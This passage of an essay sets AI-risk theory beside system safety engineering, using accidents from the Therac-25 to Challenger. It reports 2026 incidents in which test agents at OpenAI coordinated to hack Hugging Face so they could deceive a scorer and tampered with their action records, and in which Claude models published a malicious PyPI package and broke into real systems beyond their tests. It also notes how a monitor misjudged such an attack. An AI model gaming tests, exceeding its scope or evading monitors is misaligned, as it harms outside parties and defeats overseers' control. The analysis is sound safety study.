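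Critics first attacked the measure, error-incoherence. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blogger who writes as RobertM objects that it ignores how large the errors are. By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, and a program whose orders average 100.01 boxes and typically vary by one is 99.99% incoherent, although it works almost perfectly. RobertM also thinks the results on size lean toward larger models being more coherent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models' errors were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. One of RobertM's readers added that Google is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but certainly more capable.

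A member of the research team replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of the conference that accepted it uses the term "incoherence", which later became "error-incoherence".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the stronger finding, about length. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If it does, the scatter may come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. This explanation has not been ruled out, but it matters less to someone who runs a plant, who needs to know that long jobs go wrong in unpredictable ways, whatever the reason.

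The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, and the longest tasks they set were software repairs. A year later OpenAI was running agents that worked for days.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had already found models cheating on its tests. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), the models were aware that their users did not want this and did it anyway. Those cases were mostly small, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online.

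OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. The agents were told that using any other route would count as a failure. But the testers estimate that in about 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness could not be used to get the flag, so many agents had an impossible task.

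OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

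The agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would reveal how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR's investigators found that the agents already had the solutions to the test. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they held back because they believed, from reading a paper about the test, that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had passed on OpenAI's early account, which was that the agents wanted the solutions.

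OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to pass the check by deception.

The investigators looked at the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were also interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. An AI sorted the agents' reasoning into these categories, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully.

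This fits the pattern the theorists described. Nobody told the agents to attack a company, and nothing suggests they bore it ill will. They had the narrow goal of passing a test, and the attack looked like a step towards it. A fault tree for the test would probably not have included agents breaking into another company to find out how their work would be marked.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its staff could have stopped the agents at any time, but like Wiener's operators, they lacked the information to know that they should.

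METR's investigation has serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential material from their report. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and the investigators could not question it. The seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI did not include how training had produced the behaviour. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents ran on. It sometimes uncritically adopted the attackers' point of view.

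Some readers of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* denied that the investigation was independent. Others blamed the test, because impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat. An engineer would also start with the test. The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for a workaround, but not why so many continued after recognizing that it was forbidden.

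### Which predictions have held

The best-supported prediction is the oldest one, that a machine will pursue the measure it is given at the expense of what people wanted from it. When OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit particular weaknesses, the agents helped one another cheat to get a passing score, which made the results useless for measuring that ability.

The agents also understood the difference, like the smile-making AI that Yudkowsky described in 2013. In the transcripts that METR examined, agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Of about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six showed an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

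Unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine, a few of the agents raised ethical objections, though these rarely changed what the agents did. One refused to join because it identified the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had asked for approval complied.

The agents also gathered resources that nobody had assigned to them, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In the sample of 100, 66 wanted credentials or shared computing resources for general use. But the thesis describes an agent that sees how a resource will serve its goal, and many of these agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. Perhaps training had rewarded exploration so often that it had become a habit, which would fit Shah's view of trained systems as collections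 of rules of thumb.

The transcripts offer some evidence on whether agents act to look safe. At least 20% of the agents in them showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In about 7% of transcripts, the record shows a different command from the one the agent ran, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. The agents did model their tester, but they wrongly took it to be a program. METR's team found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people. The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, although anyone who read the transcripts would see it.

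In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating of six months earlier. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. That may be true, but it is a forecast about agents with a different target. In the incident itself, the agents used deception as a means to a score, and one reader of her post thought that was a better description than "rogue agency".

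Of the agent model's predictions, self-preservation matched events least well. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed agents to try experiments that might wreck their own runs, and several volunteered. One wrote that its utility was perhaps "already near zero", so sacrifice was rational. This reasoning holds if the agent values everyone's score. For example, if an agent has a 2% chance of passing and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the group gains 3. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let another volunteer, but METR noticed no such free-riding. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate on other tasks might explain this.

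These sacrifices are consistent with the theorists' argument, which treats survival as valuable only when it serves the goal. But the argument leads people to expect a machine that guards its own existence, and here the goal persisted after the agents pursuing it had stopped. The first organizer of the message board handed its notes to a successor that had the same task and a much larger budget. The incident provides little evidence about whether agents would resist being switched off. A large share of them stopped simultaneously early on July 12, apparently because something outside had ended their runs, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents had expected it.

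The break-in is also relevant to the hot mess. Individual agents were often erratic. They announced false patterns with confidence, impersonated one another by accident, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Yet the group pursued the same project for days. One possible reason is that hundreds of agents working in parallel do something like the averaging that Hägele and colleagues tested. One agent's blunder rarely stops the rest, so random errors partly cancel out while their shared aim remains. If that is right, a group of inconsistent agents can pursue a wrong goal more steadily than any one of them. The researchers anticipated this in their warning about badly specified goals, but not in their forecast of industrial accidents.

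In the LessWrong discussion, a site staff member wrote that "what was predicted has been observed", then admitted to having predicted only the broad outline. The early theorists mostly imagined one superintelligence with a plan. In 2026, a large group of agents with limited budgets appeared instead. They appointed coordinators, assigned work, claimed ownership of shared files and vetoed one another's plans. Shah had thought Leveson's method a poor fit for AI because a single network has no layers of organization that people can describe, but these agents built some such layers in under a week.

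## System boundaries and the people who operate the machine

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a test, a scorer, a network and OpenAI's staff around them. Analysts of the break-in could include more or less of this, depending on where they draw the system boundary, the line between the system they examine and its surroundings. The early theorists and the system safety engineers drew that line in different places.

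### Two drawings of one hospital

In the agent model, the system boundary surrounds only the decision-maker, and everything else is its "environment". The decision-maker receives observations and rewards from the environment and acts on it. In the hospital, only the ordering software is inside the boundary. The shelves, suppliers, nurses, managers and off switch are all outside. The software observes stock counts and recorded shortages, and it acts by placing orders. A nurse who records a shortage is modelled as a source of observations, just as a barcode scanner is.

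System safety engineers set the system boundary much more widely. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, is the manual for Leveson's method of hazard analysis. It calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommends including whatever the designers have some control over. At a nuclear plant, that includes a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city.

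Control and feedback join the parts inside this line. Each controller gives instructions to the level below and needs to learn what happened there. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of lecture slides, puts operations management at the top, then human operators, then automated controllers, and the physical process at the bottom. For the hospital's drug supply, the drawing might look like this:

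| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it needs | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulator | Which drugs hospitals may use, and their labels | Reports of patients harmed | A warning arrives months late |
| Hospital managers | Staffing, budgets and the software's target | Shortage figures and complaints | They cut the staff who count the shelves |
| Pharmacists | Limits on the software's orders | Shelf counts and alerts | They approve an order they had no time to read |
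| Ordering software | Orders and deliveries | Stock records | It cancels an order because a record is wrong |

The analyst then asks how each instruction could lead to a loss. An order for insulin might never go out, might specify the wrong strength, or might arrive after the weekend. A repeat order might stop a week too soon.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson drew a structure of this kind for the whole American drug supply, including Congress, the drug regulator, researchers, scientific journals and insurers. She also noted that a missile is usually safe if nobody launches it, but a patient who does not get a drug may die of the illness.

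Early AI risk theorists asked whether a machine would let people switch it off. In a hospital that orders insulin through software, somebody also has to plan who will order it once the software is off, because an unplanned shutdown could leave a ward without any.

The agent model makes it easier to notice a different danger, that the software might manipulate people. The model treats the nurse as part of the software's environment, so influencing her is an action like any other, and a theorist will ask what the software could gain by it. The engineers' drawing shows instructions running down from people to software. An analyst could add an arrow for software that manipulates its pharmacist, but would have to think of that possibility first.

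### Where machine learning puts the line

Researchers who train agents by reward often count very little as part of the agent. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside it, including the calculation of its reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* applies the same rule to a robot's motors and sensors. The rule is convenient as long as the agent cannot reach whatever calculates its reward, as AIXI could in the score box example.

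A program that prepares data for an agent can count as part of the agent or part of its environment, and *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that this choice also changes the calculated value of a situation. Suppose a program in the hospital reports ten boxes of morphine without giving the strength. The boxes are worth 1 to the ward if they are the right strength and 0 if they are not. If the program belongs to the agent, the two strengths are separate situations with values of 1 and 0. If it belongs to the environment, the agent faces a single situation, "ten boxes", worth 0.5 if both strengths are equally common.

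In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to connect the theorists' worries to systems that people could already build and test. They thought that talk of superintelligent agents with wrong goals could become needlessly speculative. Two of the six researchers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013. The paper took up the engineers' word "accident" but, unlike Leveson, whose definition starts from the loss, defined it by the designer's intention: someone had an objective in mind, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

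They illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans an office. The last column applies each one to the hospital.

| Problem | Cleaning robot | Ordering software |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that route is quicker | Fills its own wards by emptying the region's only supplier |
| Reward hacking | Disables its vision so that it finds no mess | Makes shortages tedious to record |
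| Scalable oversight | Must tell lost phones from rubbish but can seldom ask | Must choose substitute drugs but can seldom ask a doctor |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Tries out a new supplier with the only insulin order |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office habits in a factory | Uses its summer forecasts in a flu epidemic |

The cleaning robot in the example works alone. People design it and occasionally answer its questions, and they might point out new kinds of mess if it did not hide when they were around. The example has no cleaning supervisor, and nobody trains the office staff to work around the robot.

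Some of the proposed remedies still came close to hazard analysis. One was to penalize the robot for entering situations where it could easily do harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. Such a situation is nearly a hazard in Leveson's sense. A system safety engineer would also consider controls outside the robot, such as a lock on the door.

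Another remedy was to penalize change. Amodei and colleagues warned that a simple version would make the robot resist changes that people cause. Suppose a ward has 100 boxes of painkillers and its patients will use 30 by tomorrow. If the penalty measures any difference from today's stock, the software has a reason to keep patients from taking their painkillers. If it measures the difference from what would have happened without the software, the baseline is 70 boxes, and the patients' use incurs no penalty. But ordering 30 replacements would then be penalized, so the designers still have to specify which changes they want.

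### The categories meet real accidents

Raji and Dobbe's workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024, though Dobbe was citing it by 2022) applies three of the five categories to real cases. For safe exploration, it uses two fatal crashes. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The test driver, whose job was to take over when necessary, had been looking at a phone.

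Uber's managers could supervise drivers by reviewing recordings of them, but "rarely did so", according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The NTSB attributed the problem to the company's safety culture.

The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the bright sky and drove into the truck, killing the Tesla's driver, who could have overridden the system at any time. The NTSB found that the car checked drivers' attention by how they handled the steering wheel, which was not an effective way to keep them engaged.

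Raji and Dobbe illustrated the problem of scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from seeing patients' records, so they trained Watson on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor relied on Watson to treat a patient.

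Their example of side effects was a contest in which Netflix released viewing records so that outsiders could improve its recommendations, and a subscriber sued over the privacy of those records. They added harms from building AI, such as poor pay for data labelers. They concluded that the original categories left out engineering mistakes, the people who operate and manage a system, and the people it harms who have no say in its design.

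The cases fit the categories loosely. Amodei and colleagues had said they supported work on privacy but were leaving it aside, so the Netflix case shows only that their topic did not cover all of AI's harms. A car that mistakes a truck for sky seems to fit distributional shift, a category Raji and Dobbe did not examine, at least as well as the one they used. Four chosen cases also can't show what share of accidents are of this kind. But the NTSB's findings about drivers and managers hold however the crash is classified, and nobody could reach them by studying the car's software alone.

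Dobbe gives an example in which the choice of system boundary determines whether anyone sees the problem. Suppose developers adjust a crime-prediction program until its outputs pass a fairness test. Police may still use it to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests may become data for the program's next version. An analyst who examines only the model will see that it passed the test but miss how the police use it and how their arrests affect later versions.

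### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Engineers who assure critical software have turned this into a criticism of the whole alignment programme. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) borrow a distinction from R. Winther and R. Fredriksen between "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, and "safe use of AI", which means relying on guards around the model. They observe that developers move towards the first approach as AI makes up more of a system, and argue that developers should do the opposite, because aligning a model nobody understands is "an intractable problem".

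They arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. A self-driving car comes first, with plenty of conventional engineering around its AI. Next are logistics systems built for one purpose, the group that includes the hospital's software. Engineers can list the hazards of such a system and work out how dependable it has to be because they know what it is for.

The systems at the far end are general language models that can operate a computer and do almost any office job. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that for these it is hard to specify correct behaviour or check for it, and that the checker will often need AI too. This weakens their contrast. If one AI has to judge whether another's work is harmful, the people who rely on it need a reason to trust the checker, so they still want safe AI for at least that component. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the checker should differ from the system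 it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable, which is easier to achieve than perfect alignment but still has to be achieved.

They also called superintelligence remote and asked for attention to the harm people might do with AI only slightly better than the systems of 2025, such as searching computers for weaknesses and attacking them. Within a year, AI systems attacked real companies without any malicious person asking them to.

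### An open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and a later search found a fourth. In each case, a Claude model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the connection was open.

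Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's new staff to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious program under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find money to pay for a number, but eventually found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the program in less than an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials collected from that system to get into one of the company's databases.

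Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and in all four runs it continued after recognizing that the company was real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, realized that the target was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

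In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An analyst who draws the wide boundary will find plenty of evidence for that view. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the data, and nobody checked the connection before the tests or watched them live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied mainly on a single layer of defence and that its monitoring had gaps, especially for tests run by outside firms.

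One new rule in that document illustrates control and feedback. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence described the state of the system, so it misled the model once that state changed. The new one is a constraint, which still applies if somebody leaves a connection open.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model single results from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. The researchers concluded that Mythos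 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. They regretted relying in July on what the models said they believed.

A British case supports the revised view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration as in the earlier case. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organizations.

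In a fault tree, the September account would be an AND gate, because harm needed both an open connection and a model that would use it. When researchers rebuilt a broken test in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If one test in 1,000 had an open connection by mistake, Mythos 5 would do serious harm in about eight tests in 10,000 and the newer models in about three. Halving the mistakes would cut the Mythos 5 figure to about four. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the model does not look for openings, but OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed.

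The agent model alone would show an analyst that the machine pursued its task past the point where it should have stopped, but it would leave out the misunderstanding with Irregular. An analyst who looked only at the control structure would find the missing barriers but would struggle to explain why one AI model stopped when it saw that its target was real and another did not.

A wider system boundary also includes how the model came to behave this way. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with some tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The other version tested as slightly less well aligned, though the difference was within the usual variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. A theorist would describe the result as a misaligned agent, while an engineer would ask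 who compared the versions and what they could measure.

### The people at the controls

Early AI risk writers cast people mainly as programmers who write the machine's goal, as the source of the values it should learn, or as gatekeepers who decide whether to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded two volunteers, each playing the gatekeeper, to release it. The volunteers had one machine to watch and one decision to make. Professional operators of dangerous machines have workloads, training and displays, and accident investigators have learned to examine all three.

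The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. In 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then corrected it to "e" for electron. She made the correction so quickly that the software missed part of it, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place.

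The operator's screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operators' manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one. She could neither see nor hear the patient, because the camera in the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. She pressed a key to continue, and the patient got a second overdose. Operators were used to such messages. One at another clinic reported about 40 on some days, nearly all harmless.

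The manufacturer's fault tree left out software errors and gave the computer one chance in 100 billion of selecting the wrong energy. The machine's design also worked only if operators typed slowly and could tell a dangerous message from thousands of trivial ones. The accident at Tyler required a skilled operator, because a beginner would have made the correction too slowly to trigger the fault.

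Boeing made more explicit assumptions about the pilots of the 737 MAX. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the program relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognize a familiar problem with the tail and correct it within about four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. False sensor readings set off MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

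Boeing based its assumption on simulator tests that reproduced the tail's movement but not the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to find the cause among several alarms. Dobbe, following Leveson, writes that a person who controls a process with the help of automation needs a mental model of how the automation behaves. Pilots had no way to form one of MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing's manuals for them did not describe it.

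The Therac-25 and MCAS had no goals of their own, yet their operators could not prevent the accidents. Leveson argues that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, and Dobbe passes this rule on to AI developers. The *STPA Handbook* gives a harmless example. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator but not in the aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots kept pressing, longer and harder. The remedy was to add the missing feedback to the simulator.

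People who supervise AI now face similar conditions. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 its staff were creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, and a person had to rule on each one. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty during that time. It doesn't say how many warnings each reviewer handled or how often the warnings were wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was workload, poor alarms or something else.

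The kind of information a supervisor sees can matter as much as the amount. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor would have caught the PyPI attack. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated. When it saw only the model's actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A reassuring figure from the Therac-25 had misled its operator in much the same way, though she was supposed to be checking the machine.

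Some of the new safeguards also depend on assumptions about operators. In one mode of Anthropic's programming tool, a second AI blocks dangerous actions, and after three blocks in a row the user sees a message with the option to approve. Anthropic thinks a model could hardly carry out such an attack without the user's knowledge. That is plausible if the user reads the message, but someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests that week may not read it. An engineer would want to test whether users do so under realistic conditions. Boeing failed to run that kind of test with the full set of alarms.

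### A machine with no fixed setting

Defenders of the agent model can reply that a hospital, a clinic and a cockpit are known settings, while a general-purpose AI might write software one hour and book someone's travel the next. Nobody can list its operators, because anyone with an account can operate it. The engineers Bloomfield and Rushby have the same problem in specifying correct behaviour for such systems.

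*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, notes that safe designs often become unsafe when the system or its surroundings change in ways that break the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. Leveson recommends recording those assumptions and checking them whenever something changes. For a general-purpose AI, something changes with almost every new user. Engineers can still analyse individual uses, such as Anthropic's tests, which had a known partner, network and task. The wide boundary would have helped there, but it helps less in predicting how the same model will behave in the thousands of uses that nobody has analysed. To predict that, developers have to study the model.

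The advice to include what designers can control within the system boundary is also weaker when a component can choose how to act on its surroundings. Anthropic's staff controlled the test environment but not PyPI or the 15 systems that installed the program, so the advice places PyPI outside the boundary, like the wind at a nuclear plant. Unlike the wind, such a component can look for a way across the boundary, so a boundary that seemed reasonable during the analysis may not hold during the test.

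The theorists knew that their boundary was artificial. In 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published several papers on agents embedded in their environments. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) builds on these papers.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing it only through the screen and acting only through the controller. He is bigger than the game, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it may contain copies of her. If an identical copy faces the same choice, it is unclear whether she controls one decision or two.

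In their simplest puzzle, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and looks for proofs of how much each choice would pay. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10.

1. Suppose there were a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing.
2. The agent would find the proof and take the $5.
3. It would then be true that taking the $5 yields $5. It would also be true, in logic, that "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", because an if-statement with a false condition always counts as true.
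4. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent's axioms can establish this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore does have a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The difficulty remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. If it is certain it won't take the $10, it gives that action a probability of zero, and calculating what would follow from taking the $10 means dividing zero by zero.

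This research continued after MIRI's own programme ended. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this direct repair would fail, and the paper reports both positive and negative results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses AIXI's inability to consider other agents like itself. If two hospitals each had an AIXI, the theory's guarantees would no longer apply to either.

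The theorists did question the line around the agent, but they did so to find out how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and the world they put it in held copies, predictors and successors more often than employees. The nearest thing to an operator in Demski and Garrabrant's survey is an agent that builds a more intelligent successor and wants the successor to respect its goals. They write that this first agent might look "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology" to the successor, where the last phrase means that it divides up the world in the wrong way. The successor's task is to learn what the first agent wants, and perhaps to let it make corrections. Demski and Garrabrant treat the first agent's mistakes as fixed, whereas the engineers who studied the simulator's broken pedals changed what the pilots could feel.

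## Organizational causes of accidents

Operators have to work with the staff, alarms and information that their organizations give them. Boeing's managers decided what to leave out of its simulator tests, and the maker of the Therac-25 chose which error messages to explain. Two sociologists and a Danish safety researcher developed the best-known accounts of how organizations produce accidents. All three had been published by 1997, three years before Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute.

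### Three Mile Island

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning problems spread quickly and leave little time to improvise. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can usually sort out a problem in one department before it reaches the others.

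Perrow's main case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left two valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the valve had received a signal to close. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, an instrument reading led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

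Perrow saw little hope of preventing such accidents with more safety devices, because each device adds new interactions. He also thought that complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and that no organization can provide both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Other researchers studied organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, and thought that added checks could help. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, side with Leveson's answer to this dispute, which is that controls help if designers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Controls added afterwards gradually stop matching the system.

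Three Mile Island also fits Perrow's theory less well than he believed, because someone had already understood the interaction that confused its operators. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake about the water. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned in writing that a repeat could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

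### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied another warning that failed to prevent an accident. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had begun with the common view that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981. The design did not allow for any, so they investigated, decided the damage was within a safe margin, recorded their reasons and flew again. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually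 accept as normal something their own standards once treated as a warning.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in colder weather than on any earlier mission. They could not prove that a booster joint would fail. NASA's managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

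Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software, the next flight had a 24/25, or 96%, chance of returning, based on that record alone. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The managers had no better evidence than the engineers for their lower estimate.

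### Drift at Zeebrugge

In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why organizations drift towards accidents even when nobody decides to take a risk. He pictured an organization moving within three limits. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff cannot cope with the work; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen. Managers and workers can see the first two limits but not the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both groups push the organization towards the third limit.

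Extra layers of protection can speed up this drift. If three barriers guard against the same accident, a department that drops one saves money and sees no harm. Two other departments may drop the other two for the same reasons, leaving none in place.

One of Rasmussen's cases was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The officer who should have checked them was also expected on the bridge before departure, and managers had pressed officers to leave Zeebrugge early. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company had turned down its captains' requests for an indicator light. He assumed the doors were shut because no one had reported a problem.

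The same thing could happen in the hospital from earlier sections. Managers stop the weekly shelf count because the software is seldom wrong. Wards cut their reserve of insulin from three days to one because deliveries come daily. The pharmacy starts buying from a single supplier to get a discount. Each change saves money, and months pass without trouble. Then the supplier's workers go on strike in a week when the stock records are wrong. An analyst who looked only at the software's goal would find nothing wrong with it.

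### A race between rational teams

The early theorists did study organizations, but they studied them with the same tools that they used for machines. In October 2013, the month of Yudkowsky's debate with Steinhardt and Amodei, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
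2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

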